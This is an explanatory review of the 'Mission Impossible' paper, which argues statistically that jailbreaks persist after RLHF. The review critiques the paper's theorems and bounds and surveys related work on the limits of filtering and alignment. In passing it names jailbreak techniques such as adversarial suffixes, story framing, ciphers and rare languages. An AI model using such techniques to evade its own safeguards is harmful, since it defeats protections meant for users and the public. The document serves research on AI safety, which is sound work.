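# "Mission Impossible": a statistical argument that RLHF cannot prevent jailbreaks

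## What does the paper claim, and how does it describe a model and its answers?

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge collections of text that include hate speech, malware and false news. Developers therefore give the models further training, usually called alignment, to make them refuse harmful requests. Users keep finding wordings, called jailbreaks, that get past the refusals. *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) offers a statistical explanation of why jailbreaks persist and proposes a change to alignment training that should make them rarer.

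The paper makes three claims. First, a model that imitates its training text well will also imitate the harmful part of it. Second, jailbreaks remain possible after alignment, and the authors call them "unpreventable" given the paper's assumptions. Third, a changed training objective, E-RLHF, lowers the rate at which jailbreaks succeed. The paper supports each of the first two claims with a theorem and the third with experiments.

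Su and colleagues, who work at New York University and Meta AI, first presented the two theorems, without the new E-RLHF objective, at a workshop of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna. They added the objective and its experiments in a longer paper, which they posted as a preprint on 2 August 2024 and published at NeurIPS 2024, another of the field's main conferences.

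### How a model comes by its answers

An LLM is first pretrained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in passages of text. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model gives a high probability to the token that actually came next. The procedure rewards accurate prediction in the same way whether the text is a cake recipe or a racist rant.

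In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people then compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers usually use these judgments to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the LLM towards answers with a high predicted reward. The standard objective also penalises the LLM for drifting far from the fine-tuned model it started from, and E-RLHF changes that penalty.

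A jailbreak gets a model to give an answer that its training taught it to withhold. Some jailbreaks add a string of odd characters to a request, and others wrap the request in a story. Most keep the thing asked about the same and change the words around it, and the paper bases its framework on that observation.

### Queries, concepts and whole answers

Su and colleagues start from an analogy with attacks on image classifiers, in which an attacker alters a picture's pixels too slightly for people to notice, yet the classifier gives the wrong label. Researchers can measure the attacker's strength by the size of the alteration. Text has no such convenient measure, because a reader notices any change to a prompt. Su and colleagues therefore limit the attacker by splitting the prompt into two parts and letting the attacker change only one of them.

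The concept, written c, is the part of the prompt that stays fixed and carries its information content. The paper's harmless example is "tutorial on making a cake". The query, q, is the wording that asks for the concept. It can be as short as "Tell me how to", or it can be a longer text that sets the request in an imaginary world and asks the model to teach the user's avatar. Not every query fits every concept ("Who is a tutorial on making a cake" makes no sense), and "Mission Impossible" calls the pairs that do fit "plausible prompts".

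The framework treats each complete answer as a single unit rather than as a sequence of tokens. The authors call this unit an explanation, and the NeurIPS version notes that other researchers would say "response". A model is then a rule that gives every plausible prompt a probability distribution over explanations. The authors contrast this with the earlier theory in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024), which they say models an LLM as a generator of single sentences. Whole answers suit the subject better because a set of instructions may be dangerous even if few of its sentences are.

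Besides the model's distribution, p_LM, there is a ground-truth distribution, p_world, which gives the true probability of each explanation for every plausible prompt. Pretraining pushes the model to mimic p_world. Su and colleagues say that p_world defines "knowledge", but only in a thin sense, because it covers any replies to a prompt that occur in the world, including harmful ones.

Assumption 2.1 has two parts, both about p_world. The first is that, for any plausible prompt, only a tiny fraction of all explanations have a probability above zero. The word "Paris", for instance, has zero probability as an answer to a request for a cake tutorial. The second is that the prompt's concept alone determines which explanations have a probability above zero, a set called the distribution's support. Changing the query but not the concept can make a possible answer more or less likely, but it cannot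 add answers to the support or remove them.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the cake concept had only three possible answers: a sponge recipe, a chocolate cake recipe and a recipe told as a fairy tale. The plain query might give them probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the imaginary-world query 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. Changing the query changes the probabilities a great deal but leaves the list of possible answers the same.

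Su and colleagues call the assumption natural, and they answer apparent counterexamples by saying that if a query does change the support, part of that query really belongs to the concept. This reply makes the assumption very hard to refute, but only because the assumption now works partly as a rule for where to draw the line between query and concept. For example, a user might ask for the cake tutorial in French. One could say that French recipes already had some minute probability when the request was in English, but then the support contains nearly anything that anyone might conceivably write. Or one could say that "in French" belongs to the concept, but then a person who translates a harmful request into another language has changed the concept, which the framework's attacker may not do. Such translation is a realistic case, since Su and colleagues themselves list ciphers and little-used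 languages among the known kinds of jailbreak.

"Mission Impossible" assumes that a distribution over prompts, D_P, governs how the pretraining corpus is generated, and it calls any prompt that can be drawn from D_P a direct prompt. Many plausible prompts are not direct. The paper's example is "Who is James Bond" followed by a random string of symbols. This prompt appears nowhere on the internet, yet people can make sense of it. Theorem 1 covers only direct prompts, so it describes how a model responds to plain requests.

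### What counts as harmful

Su and colleagues define harmful behaviour as any unintended behaviour, and they assume that every explanation is either harmful or safe. They acknowledge that, in practice, what counts as harmful depends on culture, law and social norms.

The harmful set of a concept, E_h(c), contains the harmful explanations in its support. A concept counts as harmful if, for every plausible query, p_world gives the harmful set a total probability of at least 1 − η, where η is a threshold chosen in advance. With η = 0.1, at least 90% of the probability must fall on harmful answers, however the query is worded. The paper's informal definition is weaker, requiring this only for direct prompts, but even that is demanding. For example, "Explain why nobody should try" is an ordinary query, and the world's answers to it are mostly safe, so a concept that combines with it would not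 count as harmful. Presumably the defense is again that the query introduces a different concept.

Every harmful concept also has a safe set, E_s(c), which contains the answers developers would like the model to concentrate on. These include the safe explanations that p_world already supports and answers people design for the purpose, such as refusals that begin with "Sorry". The strength of the theorem depends on α, the share of direct prompts whose concept is harmful.

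### Theorem 1

For their theorem, Su and colleagues measure how badly a model imitates the world by the total variation distance between p_world and p_LM for a given prompt. This is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any one set of answers. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no answers. The training error, R̂, is the average of this distance over the n prompts in the training corpus. The population error, R, is its expected value for a new prompt drawn from D_P. The generalisation gap, R − R̂, is how much worse the model does on new prompts than on those it has seen.

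The result belongs to a family called PAC-Bayesian bounds, which deal with a probability distribution over models and not with one particular model. The prior, π, is the distribution over models before pretraining, and the posterior, ρ, is the distribution afterwards. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL[ρ‖π] measures how far training has moved the one from the other. The last symbol, δ, is the risk that an unrepresentative draw of training prompts makes the bound fail. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average generalisation gap of models drawn from ρ is at most

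ϱ = √( (KL[ρ‖π] + log(1/δ)) / (2n) )

and their average error on direct prompts with a harmful concept is at most

(R̂ + ϱ) / α,

where R̂ is now also an average over ρ.

More training prompts shrink ϱ, and a greater divergence of the posterior from the prior enlarges it. In the proof, each prompt's error lies between 0 and 1, so swapping one prompt changes the training average by at most 1/n. Hoeffding's lemma uses this to limit how far the training average can be from the true average. Markov's inequality then introduces δ, and moving from the prior π to the posterior ρ adds the KL term.

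The division by α comes from a simpler argument. Total error is α times the error on harmful prompts plus (1 − α) times the error on all other prompts. The second term cannot be negative, so α times the harmful error is at most R̂ + ϱ, and dividing by α gives the bound. The bound therefore allows for the worst case, in which the model makes all its mistakes on harmful prompts.

A small error on harmful prompts is bad for safety, which follows from the definition of total variation. If p_world gives the harmful set a probability of at least 1 − η, and the model's distance from p_world is t, then the model gives that set a probability of at least 1 − η − t. With η = 0.1 and t = 0.05, at least 85% of the model's probability lies on harmful answers, so users can get them without a jailbreak. The reasoning doesn't depend on the answers being harmful and would apply equally to cake recipes.

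All this assumes a low training error, which "Mission Impossible" justifies rather quickly. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, which in the paper's framework amounts to minimising the KL divergence between p_world and p_LM. Pinsker's inequality says that total variation is at most √(KL/2), so the paper argues that total variation should be small too. But these distributions are over whole answers, and KL divergence adds up over tokens. A divergence of only 0.01 per token adds up to 3 over a 300-token answer. Pinsker's inequality then gives an upper bound of 1.22, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1.

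### The bound in numbers

Su and colleagues describe their bound as non-vacuous, meaning that ϱ is below 1. Their appendix estimates the KL term and n. For the KL term, they take π and ρ to be bell-shaped distributions over a model's K parameters, with ρ centred on the learned values and each parameter's spread equal to β times its size. The divergence is then K/(2β²), which equals K when β = √2/2. For n, they assume that long prompts and answers are rarer than short ones but come in more variants. With one choice of constants, each distinct prompt accounts for 272 tokens of the corpus on average. From corpora of trillions or tens of trillions of tokens, they conclude that n exceeds 10^10, while K lies between 10^6 and 10^9.

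With 10^9 parameters and 10^10 distinct prompts, ϱ is the square root of 0.05, or about 0.224, which is below 1. The log(1/δ) term is negligible because at δ = 1% it adds 4.6 to a billion.

These figures depend on a generous choice of β, however. A β of √2/2 means that ρ scatters every parameter around its learned value with a standard deviation of 71% of that value's magnitude. The training error in the theorem is the average error of these scattered models, and it is hard to see how they could still predict text well. If β is 0.1, the KL term rises to 50K and ϱ to about 1.6. The proof also requires a prior that is independent of the training data, but the spread of this prior depends on the learned parameters.

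ϱ also depends on the size of the training corpus. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open training corpus and summarises other developers' disclosures, puts the corpus of Meta's Llama 2 at 2 trillion tokens. At 272 tokens per prompt, that is about 7.4 billion distinct prompts. For the Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, ϱ is then about 2.2, even with the β used in "Mission Impossible".

But the statement about harmful prompts depends on ϱ/α, which the paper does not calculate. Its only cited figure for α comes from *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), where an automatic classifier rated about 0.2% of the documents in the pretraining corpus as more likely than not to be toxic. Dividing 0.224 by 0.002 gives about 112. The error can never exceed 1, so a bound of 112 gives no information about it, even if the training error is zero. To bring ϱ/α below 1 at this α, with a billion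 parameters, the corpus would need about 1.25 × 10^14 distinct prompts, more than ten thousand times the number assumed.

Su and colleagues call the 0.2% figure "an extremely loose lower bound" for α because the classifier scored each document line by line and averaged the scores. They point out that the lines about chemistry in a guide to building a bomb would pass as harmless, and so might the whole guide. They conclude that α is not too small, but concede that the existing literature does not allow an accurate estimate.

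Their complaint about the figure is fair. The classifier behind the *Llama 2* figure, HateBERT, also detects hateful language rather than dangerous instructions, and it counted documents, whereas α is a share of prompts. Still, with ϱ at 0.224, the bound falls below 1 only if more than 22% of all direct prompts have a harmful concept, even assuming no training error. That is over a hundred times the measured share, and it seems very unlikely that the true share on the web is so high.

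The claim that pretrained models reproduce harmful text is believable because models learn in pretraining to imitate their training text, and some of that text is harmful. Theorem 1 adds little support. Touvron and colleagues deliberately left toxic material in the corpus so that the model would generalise better to later tasks. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, instead filter the data for safety before the model learns from it, because unsafe patterns are, they argue, hard to remove afterwards. The weakness of Theorem 1's bound does not affect the claim about jailbreaks after alignment, because Theorem 2 does not use the bound and assumes that harmful answers remain among those the model can give.

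## Why would jailbreaks survive alignment training?

Theorem 2 is about how well alignment training withstands an attacker who rewords harmful requests. Su and colleagues treat each way a model could respond to a request as a point in a space, divide the space into safe and harmful parts, and calculate how much of the space the attacker can't reach.

### Responses as points in a triangle

Suppose a harmful concept has only three possible answers: a set of dangerous instructions, a refusal and a safety warning. Given a plain request, an aligned model might produce them with probabilities of 0.05, 0.80 and 0.15. Any three such numbers, none of them negative and adding up to 1, mark a point in a triangle. At each corner the model always gives the same answer, and at the centre it gives all three equally often. A fourth possible answer turns the triangle into a tetrahedron. With n possible answers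 the shape has n corners and n − 1 dimensions, and the paper calls it the output simplex of the concept. (In Theorem 1, n was the number of training prompts. Here it counts answers.)

A threshold p, chosen in advance, splits the simplex into a harmful zone, where the harmful answers have a total probability of at least p, and a safety zone, where they have less. A prompt jailbreaks the model if it puts the model's point in the harmful zone. With p = 0.1, the point for the model above is in the safety zone, because the dangerous instructions have a probability of 0.05.

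Su and colleagues want p to be very small, because an attacker can send the same prompt repeatedly and needs only one harmful answer. Getting one takes at most 1/p tries on average in the harmful zone, which is 10 tries if p is 0.1 and 100 if p is 0.01. But a smaller p makes the safety zone smaller.

In the triangle, with p = 0.1, the harmful zone is a smaller triangle that shares the corner for dangerous instructions and has sides 90% as long. It covers 0.9², or 81%, of the area, which leaves 19% for the safety zone. If a second set of dangerous instructions replaces the safety warning, the safety zone shrinks to a triangle at the refusal corner with 1% of the area. Both cases require a total harmful probability below 10%, but far fewer points meet that requirement when there are two harmful answers.

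### What alignment leaves in place

The theorem rests on Assumption 4.1, which describes the answers an aligned model can give to any plausible prompt with a harmful concept. There are many possible answers, and they consist of a harmful set, a safe set and a comparatively small set of unrelated answers. Alignment can therefore make harmful answers less probable, but it cannot make them impossible. The assumption also rules out a model that gives one fixed reply to everything.

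Su and colleagues defend each part of the assumption separately. They argue that there are many harmful answers because harmful instructions are usually long and can be phrased in many ways, and few unrelated answers because models seldom reply with something irrelevant. They concede that the survival of harmful answers is "seemingly surprising" and support it with 2023 experiments by Huang and colleagues, who got varied harmful answers from several aligned models with plain requests by changing only the settings that control how a model picks its next token.

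The workshop paper cites a related finding about GPT-2, a small early language model. Lee and colleagues (2024) identified components of the model associated with toxic text and found that direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used form of RLHF, did not suppress them. Both results suggest that alignment hides harmful behaviour more than it removes it. Neither shows that every harmful answer remains possible for every prompt, which the assumption requires.

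Other theorists have made the same assumption. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, describes an aligned model as a mixture of a safe mode and a harmful mode. It assumes that alignment lowers the probability of the harmful mode, λ, but never to zero. Its use of this assumption is not evidence that the assumption is correct.

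### An attacker of limited strength

Under Assumption 4.2, an ε-bounded adversary can start from a direct prompt and change the query to move the model's point towards the harmful zone by a distance of at most ε. Su and colleagues allow several measures of distance, including total variation, but their proof uses the ℓ1 distance, which adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the answers.

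In the earlier example, the model's probabilities were 0.05, 0.80 and 0.15. If a new query changes them to 0.10, 0.75 and 0.15, one probability rises by 0.05 and another falls by 0.05, so the ℓ1 distance is 0.1. The dangerous instructions now have a probability of 0.10, which meets the threshold, so the query is a jailbreak. An adversary needs an ε of at least 0.1 to make this change.

The proof requires that the adversary can use the full distance ε in the right direction. The paper assumes this ability and does not derive it from how models react to text.

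### The proof

The proof first calculates the harmful zone's share of the simplex. If h of the n possible answers are harmful, this share is the probability that a Binomial(n − 1, p) variable is at most h − 1. Such a variable counts the successes in n − 1 independent trials that each succeed with probability p. Su and colleagues obtain the formula by repeated integration, but a stick cut at random gives it more quickly. If a stick of length 1 is cut at n − 1 places chosen at random, the lengths of the n pieces add up to 1, so they mark a point in the simplex, and every point is equally likely. The first h pieces from the left stand for the harmful answers. Their total length is at least p exactly when no more than h − 1 cuts land within the first p of the stick, and each cut lands there with probability p.

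An adversary who can change a model's distribution over answers by an ℓ1 distance of ε can shift a probability of ε/2 from safe answers to harmful ones, because the safe total falls by ε/2 and the harmful total rises by ε/2. The adversary can therefore push a model into the harmful zone if its harmful answers already have a total probability of at least p − ε/2. The same binomial formula, with p − ε/2 in place of p, gives the share of the simplex within the adversary's reach. Total variation is half the ℓ1 distance, so an adversary with the same ε in that measure could shift twice as much probability, which means the ℓ1 calculation gives the lower estimate of the adversary's reach.

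With ten possible answers and p = 0.1, the shares are as follows.

| Harmful answers out of 10 | Harmful zone | Within reach of an adversary with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.7% | 63.0% |
| 2 | 77.5% | 92.9% |
| 5 | 99.9% | more than 99.99% |

The first row comes from 0.9⁹ and 0.95⁹. The plain request is enough in 38.7% of the simplex, and the adversary has to reword it in another 24.3%. Both cases count as success under Theorem 2.

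These are volumes, and a model's point need not be equally likely to fall anywhere in the simplex, since training aims to put it in the safety zone. The paper represents the outcome of alignment as a probability distribution, γ, over the models that training might produce. For a fixed prompt, γ gives a distribution, γ_c, over points on the simplex. γ_s is the highest ratio of γ_c's density to the uniform density anywhere outside the adversary's reach. The chance that training yields a safe model is then at most γ_s times the volume outside that reach. Similarly, if a district covers 37% of a country and no place in it gets more than twice the national average rainfall, the district gets at most 74% of the country's rain.

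The theorem follows by subtracting from 1. Su and colleagues replace the binomial formula with its normal approximation and state that the adversary can find a jailbreaking prompt with probability at least

1 − γ_s × (1 − Φ(a_ε)),

where

a = (h − 1 − (n − 1)p) / √((n − 1)p(1 − p)) and a_ε = a + ε√(n − 1).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. The binomial variable has a mean of (n − 1)p, and the denominator of a is its standard deviation, so a is the number of standard deviations that h − 1 lies above the mean. The term ε√(n − 1) is the adversary's contribution, which grows with the number of possible answers. The proof assumes that p is below one half. It obtains a_ε by simplifying a longer expression, which is valid if a is zero or more but can slightly overstate the adversary's reach if a is negative.

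The normal approximation is meant for large n and is poor for ten answers. With one harmful answer, a is −1 and Φ(a) is 16%, but the true share is 38.7%. With the adversary added, a_ε is −0.7 and Φ(a_ε) is 24%, but the true share is 63.0%.

For a larger example, suppose 80 of 1,000 possible answers are harmful, and p and ε are still 0.1. The harmful zone fills only about 1.4% of the simplex, but a_ε is 0.96, so by the theorem at least 83% of the simplex is within the adversary's reach. The exact figure is above 99.9%. In a space with this many dimensions, nearly all the volume of the safety zone lies close to its boundary.

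### What the probability refers to

In the example with ten answers and one harmful one, suppose γ_s is 1, so that training is no more likely than a uniform draw to land in any part of the safe region. With the exact volumes, the bound is then 63.0%. If γ_s is 2, the bound falls to 26.0%. If γ_s is above about 2.7, the bound is negative and gives no information.

The 63.0% means that if developers repeated the alignment process many times, with different random outcomes in training each time, an adversary could jailbreak at least that share of the resulting models on this one concept. It does not mean that 63.0% of attempted attacks succeed. For any single finished model, a suitable query either exists or does not, and the theorem does not show how long the adversary would have to search for it. The figure is also not a share of harmful topics, because each concept has its own n, h and γ_s.

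The theorem is titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable", but in their slides Su and colleagues write that "Jailbreak is hard to avoid after alignment", which fits a bound that stays below 100% even in favourable cases. They also state the main condition, which is that training must not concentrate models in "an extremely safe area".

### Why written refusals fall behind

Su and colleagues conclude from the volumes that the larger the harmful set is relative to the safe set, the smaller the safety zone and the harder it is for training to put a model there. The harmful set from the pretraining corpus is large because there are so many ways to write harmful text. Su and colleagues argue that people, who have to write additional safe answers by hand, cannot realistically write enough to offset it.

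When there are many possible answers, the binomial formula shows that the harmful zone fills nearly the whole simplex if the fraction of answers that are harmful is clearly above p, and almost none of it if the fraction is clearly below p. With 1,000 answers and p = 0.1, for example, the harmful zone fills practically 100% of the simplex if 150 answers are harmful and practically none of it if 50 are. At this p, the safety zone is larger than the harmful zone only if there are at least about nine safe answers for every harmful one. An adversary with ε = 0.1 lowers the effective threshold to 0.05, which raises the required ratio to about nineteen to one. With p = 0.01, the required ratio is about 99 to one even without an adversary.

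If every possible phrasing of a dangerous text needs at least nine refusals to offset it, hand-written examples will not be enough. This conclusion assumes that each phrasing counts as a separate answer, and it leaves out refusals that the model learns to phrase for itself. It motivates the paper's proposed change to RLHF, which tries to enlarge the safe set without asking people to write more.

### From images to text

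The proof strategy comes from research on image classifiers. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked whether every classifier must have adversarial examples, which are images it labels wrongly after a small change. In their simplest case, the images are points on a sphere in n dimensions. They choose a class whose label covers at most half of the sphere. An isoperimetric inequality, a result about the smallest boundary that can enclose a given volume, then guarantees that almost every point on the sphere is in or near the region with the other labels.

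For a random image from the class, the chance that the classifier already mislabels it, or does so after a change of at most ε, is at least

1 − V_c × √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

V_c is the peak density of the class relative to a uniform distribution, and plays the same role as γ_s in Theorem 2. On a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions, with ε = 0.1 and V_c = 1, the chance is at least 99.6%. A second theorem covers the more realistic case of a cube, where every pixel value is between 0 and 1.

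Su and colleagues kept the final step of the image theorem by Shafahi and colleagues, which bounds the chance of safety by the peak density times the leftover volume, and changed most of what comes before it. The image theorem measures the change to the input pixel by pixel, while Theorem 2 measures the change in the output distribution. Theorem 2 also treats the prompt as fixed and the model as random, whereas the image theorem treats the classifier as fixed and the image as random. Theorem 2 does not use the isoperimetric inequality, which the image theorem requires because its class regions can have any shape. The harmful zone in Theorem 2 has a flat boundary in a known position, so the binomial formula gives its volume directly.

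The last change affects the argument most. An attacker who can edit an image can produce any nearby picture by setting the pixels. With a language model, however, the attacker can't set the output probabilities directly and can only try different queries and see how the answers change. Theorem 2 therefore needs Assumption 4.2, which has no counterpart in the image theorem.

Shafahi and colleagues called their title's question about inevitability "ill-posed", because the limits depend on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures a change. If a class is highly concentrated, V_c is large and the guarantee disappears. They compared MNIST (handwritten digits) with CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). With the digits enlarged, the two had about the same number of dimensions (3,136 and 3,072), yet classifiers for the photographs were far easier to fool. The researchers attributed this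 at least partly to the photographs being more spread out.

*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes the same point against volume arguments in general. If natural images all lie at the centre of their region, far from any boundary, it does not matter that most of the region's volume is near the edge. For language models, the corresponding quantity is γ_s, which Su and colleagues do not estimate for any real model.

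## Does the theorem show that RLHF cannot prevent jailbreaks?

Theorem 2 shows that jailbreaks remain if training leaves a model's outputs spread widely enough over the simplex and the attacker can move them far enough. It doesn't show that RLHF leaves outputs so spread out, or that real attackers can move them so far. The theorem is therefore weaker than Su and colleagues' slides suggest when they call it "an impossibility result on avoiding jailbreak under current RLHF-based safety alignment". The objections to this stronger reading come from the theorem's own formula and assumptions, not from published critics, and the paper replies at least partly to most of them.

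### An empty bound when training works

Suppose a harmful concept has ten possible answers, five of them harmful, p is 0.1, and the attacker cannot reword the request (ε = 0). By the binomial formula, the safety zone is only 0.089% of the simplex. The theorem then implies that training produces an unsafe model with probability at least 1 − 0.00089 × γ_s, where γ_s is the peak density of training outcomes in the safe region, relative to a uniform draw. This bound is 91% if γ_s is 100, about 11% if γ_s is 1,000, and zero or negative if γ_s is about 1,122 or more.

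The smallest γ_s that fully successful training can have is also 1,122. If every training run ends in the safety zone, all the probability lies in 1/1,122 of the simplex, so the density somewhere must be at least 1,122 times the uniform density. The bound is therefore empty whenever training always succeeds, as it must be if the theorem is true. Getting a high bound requires already knowing that training does not concentrate models in the safety zone, which is most of what a proof that jailbreaks are "unavoidable" would need to establish.

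Su and colleagues can answer that they state this condition openly and that it is demanding. If the attacker's ε is 0.1, the minimum factor by which training must favour some part of the simplex rises from 1,122 to about 30,100. But such ratios are easy to reach when the simplex has many dimensions. With ten answers, a copy of the simplex with sides about 46% as long has 1/1,122 of the volume. With 1,000 answers, a copy with sides 2% shorter has about one part in 580 million of the volume.

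When the bound is empty, the theorem can't settle whether models can be jailbroken, so an empty bound is no evidence of safety. Take the earlier example, in which 80 of 1,000 answers are harmful and p and ε are both 0.1. Suppose training only keeps models inside the 2% smaller copy of the simplex that shares a refusal corner with the full one, and is otherwise random. More than 99.9% of the resulting models would still be within the attacker's reach, even though γ_s would be about 580 million and the bound would be far below zero.

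If repeated runs of the same training recipe produce similar models, as one would expect, then γ_c is highly concentrated somewhere. The location is what matters, and one finds it by testing models.

### Where RLHF comes in

Theorem 2 is not specific to RLHF. Su and colleagues treat alignment as any change from ρ, the distribution of models after pretraining, to another distribution, γ, and they say that they cannot characterise the change more finely. The new distribution could equally come from supervised fine-tuning on refusals or from a method not yet invented. Provided the assumptions hold, γ could even be the same as ρ, with no alignment training.

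The theorem therefore can't be used to rank training methods. It gives no reason to expect that replacing RLHF would help, unless the replacement concentrates models more deeply in the safety zone, makes them less sensitive to rewording, or removes harmful answers altogether.

Even if this generality is a strength, the paper's separate argument connecting the theorem to RLHF concerns only the model's support, the set of answers with nonzero probability. The KL term keeps harmful answers in that set, but a model can still be very safe. Su and colleagues concede in a footnote that training can push the probability of such answers close to zero. A model whose harmful answers have a total probability of one in a billion is deep inside the safety zone for any threshold Su and colleagues have in mind, so an attacker would have to move it almost the whole way to p.

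### The attacker's reach

Assumption 4.2 is worded as a limit on the attacker, but the proof uses it as a guarantee that the attacker can move the output by the full ε towards harm. The limit does not imply the guarantee. For example, rewording a prompt so that the model switches from one refusal to another may move its point a long way across the simplex without making any harmful answer more likely.

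If ε is at least 2p, the guarantee alone means that no training can prevent jailbreaks. The attacker can shift a probability of at least p from safe answers to harmful ones, so even a model that never gives a harmful answer to the plain request will fail. Su and colleagues want p to be very small, so a small ε is enough, such as 0.02 when p is 0.01.

ε also depends on the model as well as on the attacker. The proof uses a single ε for every model that training might produce, whereas one aim of safety training is to make a model respond in the same way however a user words a harmful request. Developers can also add defences around the model. SmoothLLM, for example, makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the responses. It comes with a mathematical guarantee against attacks that stop working once enough of their characters change. *Towards Realistic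 Guarantees* (2025) replaces this all-or-nothing condition with a probabilistic one, on the grounds that the original is too strict. These guarantees don't refute Theorem 2, since they cover only attacks that meet the stated condition, but they treat the attacker's reach as something that a defence can reduce.

In reply, Su and colleagues suggest that ε may correspond to the computing budget for altering a query. They can also point out that jailbreaks work on real models, so attackers can evidently alter some queries enough to succeed. But then the evidence that jailbreaks persist comes from the observed jailbreaks, not from the theorem.

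A smaller problem is that a_ε can overstate the attacker's reach when a is negative, meaning that the harmful fraction of answers is below roughly p. With one harmful answer in ten, a p of 0.2 and an ε of 0.1, Φ(a_ε) is 11.5%, but the longer expression that a_ε replaces gives only 10.4%. (The exact share is 23.2%, because the normal approximation is poor for so few answers.) This matters little, because the simplification gives too low a figure for any p up to 0.08, whatever the number of harmful answers, and those thresholds matter most to the paper.

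### Counting answers

In the example with five harmful answers out of ten, the harmful zone fills more than 99.9% of the simplex. If someone counts the safe answers more finely, listing 95 wordings of a refusal instead of five, then five answers out of 100 are harmful and the harmful zone fills only 2.5% of the simplex, even though the model behaves exactly as before.

A full calculation would account for this, because γ_s would change along with the volumes. But without an estimate of γ_s, the paper's informal argument that alignment is hard relies only on the volumes, which depend on how one divides text into answers.

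Su and colleagues can still rely on their argument that people cannot write enough safe answers to keep up. This is a good argument about handwritten refusals, and typical refusals are short and formulaic. But a refusal may also explain the danger, describe the law or offer a harmless alternative, at any length, so it can have as many variants as the instructions do. A model can produce these variants without having seen them. Su and colleagues already assume that models respond sensibly to prompts that appear in no training corpus, and it would be odd if this ability did not extend to refusals.

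The last step of an ordinary LLM gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens, every text is a possible answer to every prompt. Harmful answers then certainly remain possible after alignment, as Assumption 4.1 requires. But the assumption also requires unrelated answers to be comparatively few, and they are not, since the possible answers to a request for bomb-making instructions include "Paris" and endless gibberish. The assumption can hold only if answers below some minimum probability are ignored. Whether alignment pushes harmful answers below that minimum is again a question for experiments.

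### Limits that the paper states

Su and colleagues list three limitations of their framework. It permanently classifies concepts as harmful or harmless, although harm depends on context. It may not fully account for conversations with several turns, in which a model reasons and completes a task step by step. It also treats p_world and the distribution of prompts as fixed, although the world changes.

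The last two suggest that the paper may understate the danger. An attacker who can respond to a model's earlier replies has more options than one who sends a single prompt, and as the world changes, harmful topics can emerge that the alignment data never covered. None of the three involves γ_s or the attacker's guaranteed reach, which are the weakest points in the argument from the formula to the conclusion that jailbreaks are "unavoidable".

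Another impossibility claim starts from the dependence of harm on context. In *Jailbreak Paradox*, a work in progress, Rao, Choudhury and Aditya (2024) argue that no one can prevent a model from being jailbroken without a fixed and deterministic definition of alignment. Their proof resembles proofs of undecidability, which show that no procedure can answer every question of a certain kind. Since different applications call for different definitions, they conclude that the only logical solution is to restrict the power of the models. Theorem 2 does not support this conclusion, because it assumes a clear line between harmful and safe answers, which Rao and colleagues consider hard to obtain.

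### Other routes to impossibility

Wolf and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion than Su and colleagues from a different assumption. They prove, within their framework, that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can trigger it, so alignment that weakens an undesired behaviour without removing it is not safe against adversarial prompts. Their result concerns a given trained model, whereas Theorem 2 gives a probability over possible outcomes of training.

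The proof assumes that a model's output distribution is a mixture of a good component and a bad one, and the triggering prompt may have to be long. For example, suppose the bad component starts with a weight of one in a million, and each sentence of a prompt is twice as likely under the bad component as under the good one. After 20 sentences the two components have about equal weight. Wolf and colleagues thus explain how a prompt could move the output, whereas Su and colleagues simply assume that it can. But the mixture describes a real model poorly if safety training teaches the model to refuse more firmly as evidence of bad intent builds up.

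*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) tries to explain the attacker's reach by studying small changes to the numbers that represent a prompt inside an LLM. It defines refusal-escape directions as changes that move the model from refusing towards answering while it still interprets the request as harmful, and traces them to particular operations in the network. Some of these operations' contributions vanish only if exact mathematical conditions hold. Otherwise, the network's main adjustable parts have to cancel them without disturbing the mechanisms that produce good answers to harmless requests.

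Chen and colleagues call their result a conditional trade-off between safety and usefulness, and it does depend on their assumptions. They assume that the model's assessment of harm depends, locally, on a limited set of directions. They also assume that the input can vary continuously, but users can only type discrete tokens, so some directions may not correspond to any prompt a user can type. Their approach still comes closer than Assumption 4.2 to explaining why rewording a request works as a jailbreak, and it doesn't use the number of possible answers.

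If training cannot make a model safe, a natural fallback is to put filters around it. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some models, no filter on incoming prompts will work if it runs much faster than the model. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic device that hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computing. The model has time to open the puzzle but the filter does not, so the filter can't distinguish a harmful prompt from an innocent one.

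Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on the model's answers, even filters that run for longer than the model. For this result, they assume that the harm is very hard to assess, as it might be with a complicated business plan. In both cases they prove only that such models exist, using models built for the purpose. They conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals, including its weights. Training is one of the main ways to change those internals, so this is nearly the opposite of concluding that training is hopeless.

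In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) cite "Mission Impossible" and combine the two lines of thought. They consider alignment that makes harmful answers less likely but none of them impossible, followed by a filter that can query the model at most q times per prompt. They argue that some harm always gets through. Their proposition has to exclude a filter that returns a stock refusal to every prompt. For other filters, it gives a minimum rate of harm that may depend on q, and so can fall towards zero as q grows. For example, if half of a model's answers to a prompt are harmful, a filter that samples 64 answers and classifies them all correctly will find only harmful ones less than once in 10^19 attempts.

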